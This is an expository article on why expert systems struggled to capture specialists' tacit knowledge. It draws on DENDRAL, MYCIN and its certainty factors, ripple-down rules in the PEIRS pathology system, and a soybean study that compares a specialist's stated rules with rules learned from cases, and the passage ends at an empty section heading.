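# Tacit expertise and the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck in expert systems

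## What expert systems needed from human experts

An expert system is a computer program that solves specialist problems by applying facts and rules taken from experts. Researchers built the early ones in the late 1960s and the 1970s, for tasks such as identifying a molecule or an infection. In the 1980s, industry began using them to diagnose faults and configure complicated equipment. A program's abilities depended on what specialists could tell its makers, but experts who did the work well every day often had trouble explaining it in a form that a program could use. Getting expertise from people into programs was therefore slow and difficult, and engineers came to call this problem the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck.

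The computer scientist Tom Gruber worked on the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck as a graduate student in the 1980s. According to *Knowledge Acquisition*, an undated retrospective on his website, it is the main reason expert systems never became common in business computing, which settled on relational databases instead. These databases store facts in tables and do not reason from them, but they are far easier to build and maintain than expert systems. Gruber may overestimate the bottleneck's importance, as people who have spent years on a problem tend to do, and the cost of upkeep probably counted against expert systems too. Today's machine-learning models avoid the need to interview experts, because engineers train them on examples of people's decisions without asking for the reasons. These models are largely black boxes, so people now ask how the programs reach their answers, as engineers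 once asked the experts.

### Rules, and the person who writes them down

An expert system has two main parts. The knowledge base holds the facts and rules of the specialty, and the inference engine is the general program that applies them to a case. Many systems store their rules as if-then statements called production rules. MYCIN, a Stanford program that gave advice on infections, had this rule: if the culture came from the blood, and the organism in it is gram-negative (a result of a laboratory stain), rod-shaped and anaerobic, and it entered the body through the gut, then the organism is probably *Bacteroides*. The rule carries a certainty of 0.9 because the person who entered it chose 9 on a scale of 1 to 10.

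The inference engine contains no knowledge of bacteriology. To identify an organism, it can search for rules whose conclusions name one and check their conditions one at a time. For each condition, it looks in the patient's data, asks the user, or tries another rule that would determine whether the condition holds. Because the engine works the same way whatever the rules are about, a change in medical opinion should require changing only the rules.

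Experts seldom wrote the rules alone. A knowledge engineer interviewed the expert and turned the answers into rules for the program. *Knowledge Engineering*, a chapter by Buchanan and Shortliffe (1984) that draws on their work on MYCIN, defines knowledge acquisition as the "transfer and transformation" of problem-solving expertise from some source to a program. The transformation takes most of the work. Engineer and expert first have to agree on the relevant concepts and how they relate to one another, and Buchanan and Shortliffe thought this stage the hardest. Rules can then be added quickly, but a long cycle of repair follows. The expert proposes a rule or a change, the engineer enters it and reruns old cases to see whether anything has broken, and the expert tries new cases until the program makes a mistake. Buchanan and Shortliffe counted the time this cycle took among the key problems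 in building an expert system.

Knowledge acquisition was difficult partly because the engineer knew far less about the subject than the expert, who therefore spoke as if to a novice. Buchanan and Shortliffe suspected that the vocabulary people use with novices is too limited for solving hard problems. Engineers could also use textbooks and databases, or have a program derive rules from examples of correct decisions, but they usually relied on conversations with an expert.

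### DENDRAL and its chemist

Buchanan and Shortliffe trace their first encounter with the problem to DENDRAL, a chemistry program that Stanford researchers began in 1965. Much of the earlier work in artificial intelligence dealt with chess and other strictly controlled settings. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Computers, Artificial Intelligence, and Expert Systems in Biomedical Research*, DENDRAL's creators wanted to show that a computer could become an expert in a real field of science.

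DENDRAL interpreted data from mass spectrometry. A mass spectrometer bombards a sample with electrons, which turns its molecules into charged fragments, and records the abundance of fragments of each mass. From this pattern, the mass spectrum, a chemist infers the structure of the molecule. *Toward an Understanding of Information Processes of Scientific Inference* (Buchanan, Sutherland and Feigenbaum, 1969) describes how DENDRAL did the same in three steps. The program searched the spectrum for signs of familiar groups of atoms, then generated every chemically plausible structure that fitted those signs. Finally, it predicted a spectrum for each candidate and ranked the candidates by how well the predictions matched the data. In a small trial, it took two to five minutes per problem, while chemists took fifteen to forty. "Admittedly sympathetic" mass spectroscopists said that it performed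 as well as graduate students and postdoctoral fellows on this narrow task.

The program owed much of this performance to the chemistry its makers had added, which was slow work. At first, a good part of the delay came from programming. The earliest version stored the atomic weight of carbon in the code itself, so adding a new element or isotope meant rewriting the code. Later the team moved the chemical theory for the first step into tables, where they could change it by editing one entry. A chemist and a programmer could then try many versions of a rule in an hour or two, and most of that time went to the chemist deciding how to alter the rules so that the output fitted real data. Even after these improvements, Buchanan and colleagues still called eliciting and programming new information about mass spectrometry one of their "greatest bottlenecks".

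They printed a dialogue about ketones, a common class of organic compounds, condensed from several of these sessions. Both participants accepted it as fair. The programmer asked what makes a molecule a ketone, and the chemist named the carbonyl group, a carbon atom double-bonded to an oxygen atom. The programmer wrote out three molecules that fit this description. The chemist replied that only the first two were ketones and that the last was an aldehyde, which has a hydrogen atom on one side of the carbonyl group. The corrected rule required a carbon atom on both sides.

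The chemist then listed three processes that dominate when ketones break up. By the next session the programmer had coded them, and the chemist had remembered two additions while reviewing the literature the night before. One concerned the relative heights of certain peaks in the spectrum, and the other an extra peak that very often appears. For one process, the McLafferty rearrangement, the chemist could give the start and the end (an ion of mass 100 becomes an ion of mass 72) but could not say what happened in between. When the program handled that process wrongly, the pair took a long time to trace the errors, which were partly due to a basic misunderstanding by the programmer.

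Only some of this difficulty came from experts being unable to explain what they know. Buchanan and colleagues reported both that information moved from chemist to program more slowly than they would have liked and that the theory was less well defined than they had hoped. They compared the theory to that of good chess play, a collection of principles and generalisations with ad hoc rules for the exceptions. Nobody had written a complete theory of mass spectrometry, so the chemist had no finished set of rules to hand over. This limits what one can infer from DENDRAL about human memory or self-knowledge, since a young science and an expert who cannot explain their knowledge leave much the same gaps in a program.

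### Feigenbaum's two kinds of knowledge

Edward Feigenbaum, who co-wrote the DENDRAL memo, extended this complaint to the whole field. *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, a 1977 conference paper by Feigenbaum, argued that an expert program's power comes mainly from its knowledge rather than its method of inference. If so, the rate at which people can supply knowledge limits everything else, and later writers cite this paper for the idea of the bottleneck. In 1980, in *Knowledge Engineering: The Applied Side of Artificial Intelligence*, Feigenbaum called knowledge acquisition the critical bottleneck in artificial intelligence. Computer scientists were interviewing experts individually and drawing out rules of thumb one by one, and Feigenbaum wanted more automatic methods to replace this work.

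The 1980 paper divides an expert's knowledge into two kinds. The first is the facts of a field, which its members share and which fill the textbooks, journals and lectures. The second is the rules of good practice and good judgement, which a specialist picks up over years of work and which people rarely write down. An engineer can get the facts from a library but can get the rules only from a practitioner, and Feigenbaum thought that even willing experts were unable to explain them. He thought a second person could still bring them out by patiently questioning the expert about many specific problems. The aldehyde example fits that description quite well, because the general question got an answer that was too broad, while a question about a particular molecule got the right one.

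### Knowing how without being able to say

The idea that people know things they cannot state is older than expert systems. Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy, used the term tacit knowledge for what a person shows in action but does not or cannot put into words. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". An earlier book, *Personal Knowledge* (1958), gives the example of a cyclist, who keeps upright by steering towards the side on which the bicycle is falling. For a given angle of imbalance, the curvature needed varies inversely with the square of the speed. Hardly any cyclist knows this, and learning the formula would not help anyone to ride. Polanyi concluded that explicit rules cannot replace a skill. An engineer might conclude instead that other people can sometimes state what the skilled person cannot, since a physicist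 can work out the cyclist's rule from outside and a machine could steer by it.

Psychologists draw a related distinction between declarative knowledge, which people can state, and procedural knowledge, the ability to carry out a task. Most people speak their first language correctly but could not state its grammar. Anderson (1993) describes procedural knowledge as production rules, the same if-then form that the engineers used, and argues that people learn a complex skill by acquiring these rules separately. If that is right, experts do have if-then rules for an engineer to find. But in Anderson's theory, people cannot inspect their own production rules and are aware only of what the rules produce. An engineer who interviews an expert therefore collects declarative knowledge about the task, which may not match the rules the expert uses.

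Lewicki, Czyzewska and Hill count it among the least controversial conclusions in psychology that people do not become experts by learning statements alone. They mention the common estimate that mastery takes at least ten years of active experience, in fields as different as chess, livestock judging and the reading of X-rays. This supports the bottleneck less than it may seem to, because those years might add knowledge that no one can put into words, or they might mostly make knowledge that experts can put into words faster and more reliable to use, and a program does not need practice for that.

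### Three claims behind the word "bottleneck"

People who speak of the bottleneck may mean any of three things, and the remedies differ.

Experts may be slow to state their rules but eventually manage to do so. The problem is then one of time, so better tools and more engineers would help. The relevant evidence is how long each rule takes and how well the finished program performs.

Experts may leave steps, conditions or exceptions out of the rules they state. Extra hours with the expert then help only if something prompts them for the missing part. To measure what was left out, a researcher needs a fuller list for comparison, which could come from watching the expert at work or pooling what several experts say.

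Experts may also state rules that they do not use. An expert might sincerely describe the textbook method but use a different one to decide cases. A longer interview could make this worse by collecting more such rules. The natural check is to apply the stated rules to cases the expert has already decided. The fidelity of the rules is the share of these cases in which they give the expert's answer.

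Low fidelity, however, does not prove that the expert follows different rules, because a forgotten exception also produces wrong answers. For example, a program with the chemist's first definition would have classed every aldehyde as a ketone. High fidelity is also inconclusive, since two different procedures can give the same answers on ordinary cases and different answers on rare ones.

Each of these claims needs its own evidence, and the cases test them separately. The records of medical rule bases provide evidence about speed. Studies of surgeons who teach have counted the steps they leave out, and studies of mathematics tutors have compared the method they describe with the one their replies imply.

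Writers often add a stronger claim, that the more competent experts become, the less able they are to describe the knowledge they use. They usually attribute it to Donald Waterman, who called it the knowledge engineering paradox in his textbook *A Guide to Expert Systems* (1986). Paul Johnson, who studied expert reasoning at the University of Minnesota, had already described a "paradox of expertise" in much the same terms in *What Kind of Expert Should a System Be?* (1983). Waterman used the claim to warn engineers about interviews, and did not base it on measurements of how much people at different levels of skill can report. He had worked on an alternative to interviewing in 1970, a program that derived production rules for poker from examples.

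The saying that experts become less able to state their knowledge as they gain skill is better treated as a hypothesis. A test would have to define "less able" and either compare people of different skill or follow the same people as they improve. An expert who states as many rules as a trainee may still be stating a smaller share of what they know, because the expert knows more. Under Anderson's theory, the saying might be true because practice turns statements into production rules and the statements then fade from disuse. The DENDRAL chemist, who recovered two missing facts in an evening, is a mild counterexample. But those facts came back during a review of the published literature, and Feigenbaum expected published facts to give the least trouble.

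## MYCIN and PEIRS: taking rules from medical specialists

MYCIN, the Stanford program that gave advice on infections, began in 1972 with discussions between medical and computer science researchers. It used answers to questions about a patient to infer which organisms might be responsible and recommend drugs, often before the laboratory had identified anything. Its developers recorded in detail how they got the rules from specialists. They also compared the program's advice with that of physicians, and one of them later analyzed the rule base to find what the specialists had left out. The developers of PEIRS, a program for a hospital laboratory in Sydney, had spent years repairing another medical rule base. They had concluded that experts' explanations do not describe how the experts think, and they designed a method that did not depend on such descriptions.

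### One rule, from English to storage

The 1974 version of MYCIN let the user type a rule in something close to English. *Knowledge Engineering* prints the session in which a user entered the *Bacteroides* rule by typing four conditions. The first was that the organism is a gram-negative rod, and the last was that "you think" it entered through the gut. MYCIN translated the conditions into the programming language LISP, then translated the stored version back into English for the user to approve or change.

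The rule that came back was slightly different. It had five conditions, because MYCIN stored an organism's stain and shape as separate attributes. The physician's "you think" was gone, leaving a plain statement of where the organism entered. "Probably" had become "strongly suggestive evidence (.9)". These changes did little to alter the medical content, but each replaced the user's wording with a category the engineers had already set up. If a rule contained an unfamiliar term, later software first tried to correct the spelling, then asked whether the term was new and had the user define it.

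### Certainty factors

The .9 is a certainty factor, a number from −1 to 1 that measures how strongly a rule's conditions support its conclusion. A negative number means that the evidence counts against the conclusion, and 0 means that the evidence has no bearing on it.

MYCIN also had to allow for doubt about a rule's conditions, so it multiplied the certainty of the least certain condition by the rule's own certainty factor. If the first four conditions of the *Bacteroides* rule are certain, but the physician is only .7 sure that the organism entered through the gut, the rule supports *Bacteroides* at .9 × .7 = .63.

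Often several rules support the same conclusion. If one supports it at *x* and another at *y*, both positive, the combined certainty is *x* + *y*(1 − *x*), so the second rule closes part of the gap between *x* and full certainty. William Clancey, a member of the MYCIN group, gives several such rules in *The Epistemology of A Rule-Based Expert System* (1981). They concern bacterial meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain. One rule supports the bacterium *E. coli* at .4 if the patient uses steroids, and another supports it at .2 if the patient is an alcoholic. For a patient with both risk factors, the certainty is .4 + .2 × .6 = .52. A low white blood cell count supports *E. coli* at .75, and adding this gives .52 + .75 × .48 = .88. The order of the rules makes no difference, and the total can never pass 1.

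The arithmetic was easy, but experts found the numbers hard to supply. The formula treats each rule as separate evidence, but all three of these rules rest at least partly on the idea that the patient's defences are weak. Combining them may therefore count the same danger more than once, and an expert who chooses .4 without looking at the other rules cannot notice this. According to Clancey, the numbers also mixed the likelihood of an organism with the costs and benefits of treating it. A physician might well give a dangerous organism a higher number than its frequency justified.

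### Repairing the rule base

Every change to the rules went through the six-step repair cycle, in which the engineer reran old cases and the expert then tried new ones. If either set of cases revealed a problem, they returned to the first step. They stopped only when a substantial number of new cases had run without a problem.

The team built tools to speed this up. One ran a library of test cases overnight and recorded every difference the latest changes had made to MYCIN's advice. Another counted how often each rule succeeded. Some rules never succeeded, even though MYCIN tried them many times. Some of these had conditions that were too narrow, perhaps because someone had copied them wrongly. Others covered circumstances so unusual that no test case contained them, and the team left these alone because much of the specialists' expertise was in such rules. Particularly in the early years,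 much of the time also went into rewriting the program to cope with new kinds of knowledge, and the engineers spent a good deal of time trying to understand how the experts saw diagnosis and treatment as a whole.

The MYCIN team had expected the rules to be independent enough that an expert could always write a new one without looking at the rest. In practice, some experts did better when they saw similar rules first, mainly because certainty factors were hard to assign. Experts could more easily judge that a finding counted for more than one already in the program and less than another than say outright how strongly it supported a diagnosis.

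The team had also assumed that experts could ignore how the program used the rules. But an expert writing a rule sometimes needed to know when MYCIN would try it and how it would affect the final advice. Buchanan and Shortliffe later wrote that they had underestimated how much experts need to know about the whole system. Production rules had appealed largely because a specialist could state them one at a time, as they came to mind. Where these assumptions failed, the specialist also had to learn something about programming.

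TEIRESIAS, a program by Randall Davis at Stanford, let the expert correct rules while looking at a real case. When the expert ran a consultation and objected to a conclusion, TEIRESIAS led them back through the rules behind it to find the one that was wrong or missing. It also built models of the existing rules from patterns among them. If most rules about a certain kind of conclusion mentioned a particular attribute and the expert's new rule did not, the program could suggest adding it.

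Buchanan and Shortliffe considered the experiment highly successful, partly because a specific case focused an expert's attention effectively. The DENDRAL programmer had got the same benefit from asking the chemist about an aldehyde. But the infectious disease specialists who worked on MYCIN never routinely used all of TEIRESIAS, so the experiment is better evidence that the method works than that it saves much time.

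### A blinded test of the advice

An early evaluation of MYCIN, on infections of the blood, was hard to interpret because the judges knew which advice came from the program and disagreed about the best treatment. Yu, Fagan and colleagues hid the source of the advice from the judges when they evaluated MYCIN on meningitis (*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, 1979). A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult cases from a county hospital, including at least one viral, one fungal, one tuberculous and one bacterial infection. MYCIN, five members of Stanford's infectious disease faculty, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The treatment the patients had actually received was the tenth set of prescriptions.

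Eight specialists from other institutions, all of whom had published on managing meningitis, then judged the prescriptions. The judges received the prescriptions in random order and in a standard format, and did not know that one of the prescribers was a program. They rated each prescription as equivalent to their own choice, an acceptable alternative, or unacceptable. The table counts the first two ratings as acceptable.

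| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings (of 80) | Cases acceptable to most judges (of 10) | Cases in which the drugs missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty member 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty member 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty member 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
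| Faculty member 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty member 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN came first, but only two ratings out of eighty separated it from the best faculty member. The differences among the ten prescribers were statistically significant as a group (*p* < 0.01), but this does not establish that MYCIN was better than the specialists. A safer conclusion is that it did about as well as they did on ten hard cases. MYCIN also prescribed drugs sparingly. The hospital's physicians, like MYCIN, had covered every treatable organism, but in eight cases they gave two or three drugs, and in six of those eight, one drug or none would have been enough.

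Rules that specialists had put into words, with help and after many corrections, were enough for specialist-level prescribing in this narrow field. This counts against the view that tacit knowledge makes experts' stated rules useless. But the team had supplemented its interviews with published case series and hundreds of medical records from three hospitals. Yu and colleagues also tested the rules only after years of repair, so their results don't show how well the specialists' first attempts would have done.

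The evaluation also did not measure how closely MYCIN matched the experts who supplied its rules. The judges were not those experts, so they could have approved of MYCIN's prescriptions even if its own experts would have decided the cases quite differently. It is also unclear which expert a faithful program should have matched, since the judges accepted the Stanford faculty's prescriptions only 55.5% of the time. In one of the three cases where MYCIN did not get majority approval, the judges simply disagreed with one another. Four had prescribed penicillin, as MYCIN did, but the other four wanted a second drug as well.

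### What Clancey found missing

Clancey's 1983 analysis of the rules, published in *Artificial Intelligence*, grew out of GUIDON, a program that used them to tutor medical students. MYCIN could already explain itself to some extent. A user who typed "WHY" in answer to a question would see the rule MYCIN was trying to apply and its current goal. Clancey found it "completely surprising" how little these explanations could do for a student. If the rules contained what the specialists knew, they should have made good teaching material.

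MYCIN's rules did not include the reasons behind them. For example, one rule advised against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The drug binds to growing bone and permanently blackens the teeth, but the program contained nothing about bones or teeth. Knowing the reason makes the rule easier for a student to remember, and it lets a physician break the rule when a child might otherwise die from an infection.

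The other was the diagnostic strategy. The rule about alcoholism has five conditions: the infection is meningitis, there is only circumstantial evidence about the organism, the meningitis is bacterial, the patient is over 17, and the patient is an alcoholic. Only the last is the medical point of the rule. The age condition keeps MYCIN from asking whether a small child drinks. The first three determine when the rule is relevant, and their order matters because MYCIN checked conditions in sequence. It would establish that the patient had meningitis before asking whether the meningitis was bacterial. The stored rule does not distinguish between these functions.

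Clancey listed MYCIN's goals in the order the program reached them and found a sensible plan. The program first established that there was an infection, then what kind, then whether it was bacterial and finally which bacteria to treat. The specialists had written this plan into the conditions of about forty separate rules without stating it anywhere. Elsewhere the order was arbitrary. MYCIN asked about brain surgery, then crowded housing, then alcoholism, because the rules happened to be numbered 511, 533 and 535. A student watching the questions could not have told which parts of the order came from the plan and which came from the rule numbers.

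Clancey was not sure that the specialists had left out part of their reasoning. When the researchers asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, the physicians very often could not, or gave reasons so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not reporting steps they had consciously taken. Clancey thought some might never have learned the underlying causes. A physician can know that tetracycline is wrong for a small child without thinking about bone chemistry or ever having understood it. In that case the reason is missing from the rule base because it played no part in the decision.

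The strategy was different, because the physicians could, with help, supply it. Clancey's next program, NEOMYCIN, stored strategy separately from medical facts, in general rules such as considering common causes of a disease before unusual ones. Building it took many hours of consulting the original authors to work out what the old rules were for.

In at least one case, the expert's own words were clearer than the stored rule. MYCIN's rule about protein in the spinal fluid was a complicated table, with five ranges of protein and separate certainty factors for viral, bacterial, fungal and tuberculous meningitis. The expert summarized it by saying that a value under 40 suggested a virus and one over 100 suggested any of the other three. When pressed for something more general, the expert said that low protein meant an acute process and high protein a severe or long one. MYCIN had no way to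 store either statement.

Clancey argues from a close reading of the rules, not from students' test results, so the gaps he found in GUIDON's explanations do not show how much students learned from it. The gaps still matter, even in a program that gives good advice. Clancey gives the example of a fungal meningitis that people normally catch in California's San Joaquin Valley. Several years earlier, patients in the San Francisco Bay Area who had not been to the valley caught it because freak winds had carried the organism there. A specialist who understands how the infection spreads can make sense of such cases. MYCIN's rules could match the specialist on ordinary patients and still fail to account for these.

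### Experts who justify instead of reporting

The developers of PEIRS drew a more radical conclusion from a different program, GARVAN-ES1, which added clinical comments to laboratory reports on thyroid tests at the Garvan Institute of Medical Research in Sydney. GARVAN-ES1 was one of the first four medical expert systems to reach routine use. Its makers maintained it continuously from 1984 until at least 1989, asking specialists what was wrong with its comments and changing the rules accordingly. Industrial programs such as XCON, which configured computers, took similar work to maintain.

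Paul Compton and Bob Jansen, who wrote about this experience, noticed that a specialist would look at a case, give a conclusion, and point to features that supported it only if asked. According to Richards (2009) in *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research*, they argued that experts justify their conclusions in a way that fits the situation, but never explain how they reached them. *Simulated Expert Evaluation of Multiple Classification Ripple Down Rules*, a later paper on the method, therefore rejects the idea of "extracting or mining" the expert's knowledge.

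A justification can depend on the situation. Someone who mistakes a toad for a frog needs to hear about the toad's short back legs, while someone who mistakes it for a leopard needs to hear that it croaks. Both answers are true and useful, but neither defines a toad or describes how a zoologist recognises one. An engineer who stored either as a general rule would soon run into exceptions.

Compton and Jansen's method, ripple-down rules, stores each answer together with the mistake that prompted it. The knowledge base starts almost empty, and the expert works through cases as they arrive, stepping in only when the program gets one wrong. The expert then gives the correct conclusion and picks a feature that distinguishes this case from the earlier one for which the faulty rule was written. The program adds the answer as an exception to that rule. In its purer forms, the method never deletes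 or edits a rule.

Richards illustrates this with animals. Suppose that the expert has already seen a frog and a leopard, and that a toad and a panther then arrive and cause errors. The program ends up with these rules:

- If the animal croaks, it is a frog.
  - Except: if its back legs are short, it is a toad.
- If it does not croak but has black spots, it is a leopard.
  - Except: if its coat is black, it is a panther.

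The toad in this example croaks and has black spots. Before the expert added the first exception, the program called it a frog, because it tried the croaking rule first and never reached the leopard rule, which tests for spots. The program therefore showed the expert the original frog for comparison, and the expert chose the toad's short back legs as the difference. The original frog lacks that feature, so the program still classifies it correctly. The expert does not have to consider the leopard rule to make this repair.

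This avoids both assumptions that had troubled the MYCIN team. The expert does not need to look through similar rules, because the program decides where the new one belongs and supplies the one relevant old case. The expert does not need to choose certainty factors either. But the program checks the new rule only against a stored case, so it would classify a frog with unusually short legs as a toad until the expert added another exception. The expert may also have to enter the same knowledge in several places. Richards reports that in practice two or three corrections are usually enough, which makes the repetition tolerable.

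### PEIRS and its successors

PEIRS (Pathology Expert Interpretative Reporting System) used the method at St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney from 1991 to 1995. It added comments to chemical pathology reports to help the physicians who had ordered the tests interpret the results. The hospital's earlier software could produce only very general comments, for instance when a result fell outside the normal range. For anything more specific, a pathologist had to choose a comment from a bank or write one. In *Peirs*, Edwards, Malor and colleagues (1993) blame the limited success of previous attempts to automate this work on the difficulty of maintaining rule bases.

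*Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules*, an appendix to a book on the method, gives the best account of how PEIRS grew. A chemical pathology registrar, a physician still training in the specialty, built the whole knowledge base of about 2,000 rules. About 200 were in place when PEIRS went into routine use, and the registrar added the rest as errors came up. PEIRS commented on about 100 of the roughly 500 reports the laboratory issued each day, and a pathologist checked the comments. PEIRS went out of use after about four years, when the hospital installed a new information system that could not send cases to it.

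PEIRS could give only one conclusion for each case, which *Paul Compton's home page* lists among the program's limitations. A set of blood results may call for one comment on the thyroid and another on cholesterol, and a program limited to one conclusion per case needs a separate rule for every combination of comments. Later versions of the method allow several independent conclusions.

The timings come from those later versions, which Pacific Knowledge Systems sells to laboratories. Pathologists who use its software typically take a minute or two to add a rule. Slides titled *Ripple Down Rules* report on a large private practice whose pathologists added 16,558 rules in 353 hours, an average of 77 seconds each. The work also doesn't seem to get harder as the rule base grows. In one knowledge base that reached 3,000 rules over eight years, adding rules took about 28 hours in the first year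 and about 10 hours or less in each later year.

If slow elicitation is the bottleneck, these laboratories had largely removed it. But the time figures leave out most of the thinking, which the pathologist would have done anyway while checking reports. According to the appendix, adding a rule takes so little time because the pathologist has already spotted the feature that makes the comment wrong and only has to select it on the screen. The figures also come from people with an interest in the method, and Compton owns a small share of the company, as disclosed in the appendix. Still, laboratories have kept paying for the software and adding rules to it, which they would be unlikely to do if each correction broke something else.

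Pathology is also an unusually convenient subject. Every laboratory test already has a name, a unit and a normal range, so most of the relevant concepts are settled before an engineer arrives. Buchanan and Shortliffe found settling these concepts the hardest stage. Each conclusion in pathology is also only a short comment. In contrast, Erudine, another company described in the appendix, used the same approach to reproduce the behaviour of old business software, and some of its systems needed very complex outputs. Constructing these was a major task for the analyst, well beyond picking out the features that distinguish one case from another.

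### Extraction or model building

Feigenbaum and many other early engineers spoke as if expertise were a material inside the expert that an interviewer had to extract. Gaines (2000), in *Knowledge Science and Technology*, objects to this view because often the only evidence that a person has knowledge is that they perform well. Something must account for the performance, but it need not be a set of statements that the expert could give if asked the right question.

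By the late 1980s many researchers preferred to describe the engineer's work as building a model. The best-known example is KADS, a method developed by Bob Wielinga, Joost Breuker and others at the University of Amsterdam. A KADS engineer starts with a general outline of the kind of task, such as diagnosis, and uses it to interpret what the expert says. The resulting model separates the facts of the field, the inferences that use them, and the order in which the expert makes those inferences. Clancey had asked for much the same separation after seeing that MYCIN's rules mixed all three. *First generation expert systems* (1988), a review of elicitation techniques, also describes knowledge acquisition as creating a conceptual model. It warns that engineers tend to put too much faith in textbooks and in experts' claims about how they solve problems. Psychologists also distrusted plain interviews,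 and some of them worked on structured alternatives called cognitive task analysis.

What counts as a mistake depends on whether the engineer is extracting knowledge or building a model. In extraction, a rule is wrong if the expert does not actually use it, even if it gives good answers. A rule in a model may be good enough if it gives good answers and other people can understand it. MYCIN looks like a success as a model, but nobody knows how well its rules match the specialists' reasoning, because nobody compared its steps with those of the specialists who wrote the rules.

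Modelling has its own problems. Clancey warned that it could turn the expert into "a taxonomist of his own knowledge", a job for which most physicians have neither the training nor the time. Richards points out that errors can enter at several stages. The expert's internal model of the task may not match how they really do it, what they tell the engineer may not match that model, and what the engineer builds may not match what they said. Supporters of ripple-down rules therefore reject the long initial analysis in KADS, although they agree that extraction is a mistake. They would rather have the expert correct the program on real cases and look for a model afterwards, if anyone wants one. *Assessing Responses to Situated Cognition* calls for an experiment to find out how well such tools answer the objections to extraction. The success of PEIRS does not provide that test, because nobody built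 a KADS program for the same laboratory.

Clancey moved further from the idea of stored rules. By the 1990s, as Gaines describes, he had adopted situated cognition, the view that people produce their behaviour afresh in each situation rather than applying rules they already hold. Compton and Jansen argued from the same position. PEIRS fits this view well, but it would fit the older one almost as well. The registrar may have pointed to a high result because it had prompted the diagnosis, or because it was the easiest way to defend a diagnosis reached by other means. Either way, the same rule would go into the program and work equally well.

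Watching experts at work does not settle the matter, and "never" is a strong word for what Compton and Jansen saw in the maintenance of one program. Testing their claim requires cases in which the feature an expert names can vary independently of the feature that influences the expert's decision. A researcher could change only the named feature and see whether the diagnosis changes. A researcher could also derive rules from a specialist's past decisions, without asking for reasons, and compare them with the rules the specialist states.

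## Soybean diseases: a specialist's rules against rules learned from cases

In the mid-1970s at the University of Illinois, the computer scientists Ryszard Michalski and R. L. Chilausky worked with Barry Jacobsen, a plant pathologist who specialised in soybeans. They wrote down Jacobsen's rules for telling soybean diseases apart and had a learning program called AQ11 induce a second set from diagnosed cases. When they tried both sets on new cases, the induced rules did much better.

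*Knowledge acquisition by encoding expert rules versus computer induction from examples* (Michalski and Chilausky, 1999, a reprint of a 1980 paper) describes writing down experts' knowledge directly as the only method then in use. The researchers hoped to avoid this slow work, and their result shows that a program could do without most of it. The result is weaker evidence about what Jacobsen could put into words, because the two sets of rules also differed in ways other than their source.

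### Describing and scoring a sick plant

*A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois* (Michalski, Davis and colleagues, 1983) gives the fullest account of the rules. It describes PLANT/ds, an expert system that could use either the specialist's rules or those learned from cases. The team covered 17 common diseases and chose 41 descriptors, such as the month, the amount of rain or the colour of a canker on the stem. Each descriptor was a question with a fixed list of answers, chosen so that a grower could answer it without a microscope or training in plant pathology. The team also avoided unnecessary precision, so the condition of the leaves was recorded only as normal or abnormal.

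The pathologists' accounts of how they diagnosed diseases did not fit plain if-then rules, because some symptoms mattered more than others and some mattered only at certain times of year. For downy mildew, the significant signs include pale growth on the underside of the leaves and leaf spots without yellow halos. In September or October the seeds should also be mouldy, but earlier in the season their condition is irrelevant. Early leaf fall and misshapen leaves only help to confirm the diagnosis.

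PLANT/ds turned such a description into a score between 0 and 1. It averaged the significant conditions, averaged the confirmatory ones, and weighted the two averages .8 and .2. Suppose a plant falls ill in August, when rain and temperature are normal, and has mildew on the upper surface of its leaves. It meets all three significant conditions for powdery mildew: the time of year, abnormal leaves and mildew on the upper surface. It meets one of the two confirmatory conditions, because the temperature is high enough but the weather is not dry. The score is .8 × 1 + .2 × .5 = .9.

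In the team's example, downy mildew scores .79 for the same plant, since most of its other conditions hold. PLANT/ds would put powdery mildew first and list downy mildew as an alternative, as it did with any disease within .2 of the top score. If the mildew were on the lower surface instead, powdery mildew would fall to .64, just under the minimum of .65, and the program would drop it.

The team assumed the weights of .8 and .2, so any test of the stated rules also tested the engineers' weighting. The rules could score lower because of that weighting even if the pathologist had described every symptom correctly.

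### How AQ11 induced its rules

AQ11 needed only a description and a diagnosis for each plant. It took one disease at a time and looked for conditions that fitted every case of that disease and no case of any other. An invented example with five plants shows the method.

| Plant | Stem | Leaves | Soil | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | soft | yellow | wet | root rot |
| 2 | soft | green | wet | root rot |
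| 3 | firm | yellow | dry | root rot |
| 4 | firm | green | wet | something else |
| 5 | soft | green | dry | something else |

The program starts from one case of root rot, plant 1, and compares it with each plant that has a different disease. Plant 1 differs from plant 4 in its soft stem and yellow leaves, so a rule must include at least one of these to exclude plant 4. To exclude plant 5, it must include yellow leaves or wet soil.

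The program then looks for the most general descriptions that do both. It finds two, "yellow leaves" and "soft stem and wet soil". Each fits two of the three plants with root rot, so the program takes the shorter one, "yellow leaves".

That accounts for plants 1 and 3. The program sets them aside and starts again from plant 2, which differs from plant 4 only in its soft stem and from plant 5 only in its wet soil. To exclude plants 4 and 5, the description must include both features. The finished rule is that a plant has root rot if its leaves are yellow, or if its stem is soft and the soil is wet.

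This rule fits all five plants, but it would be wrong about a plant whose leaves had turned yellow for lack of iron. The program could not have learned this from the table. The real induced rules have the same weakness. One of them diagnoses purple seed stain in either of two ways, and the second requires only that the leaves are normal and the seeds are abnormal but of normal size. Presumably no other disease in the training cases produced that combination, so the program did not need to include the seeds' purple colour. A new disease that affected the seeds in this way and left the leaves normal would probably be misdiagnosed as purple seed stain.

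### Two sets of figures

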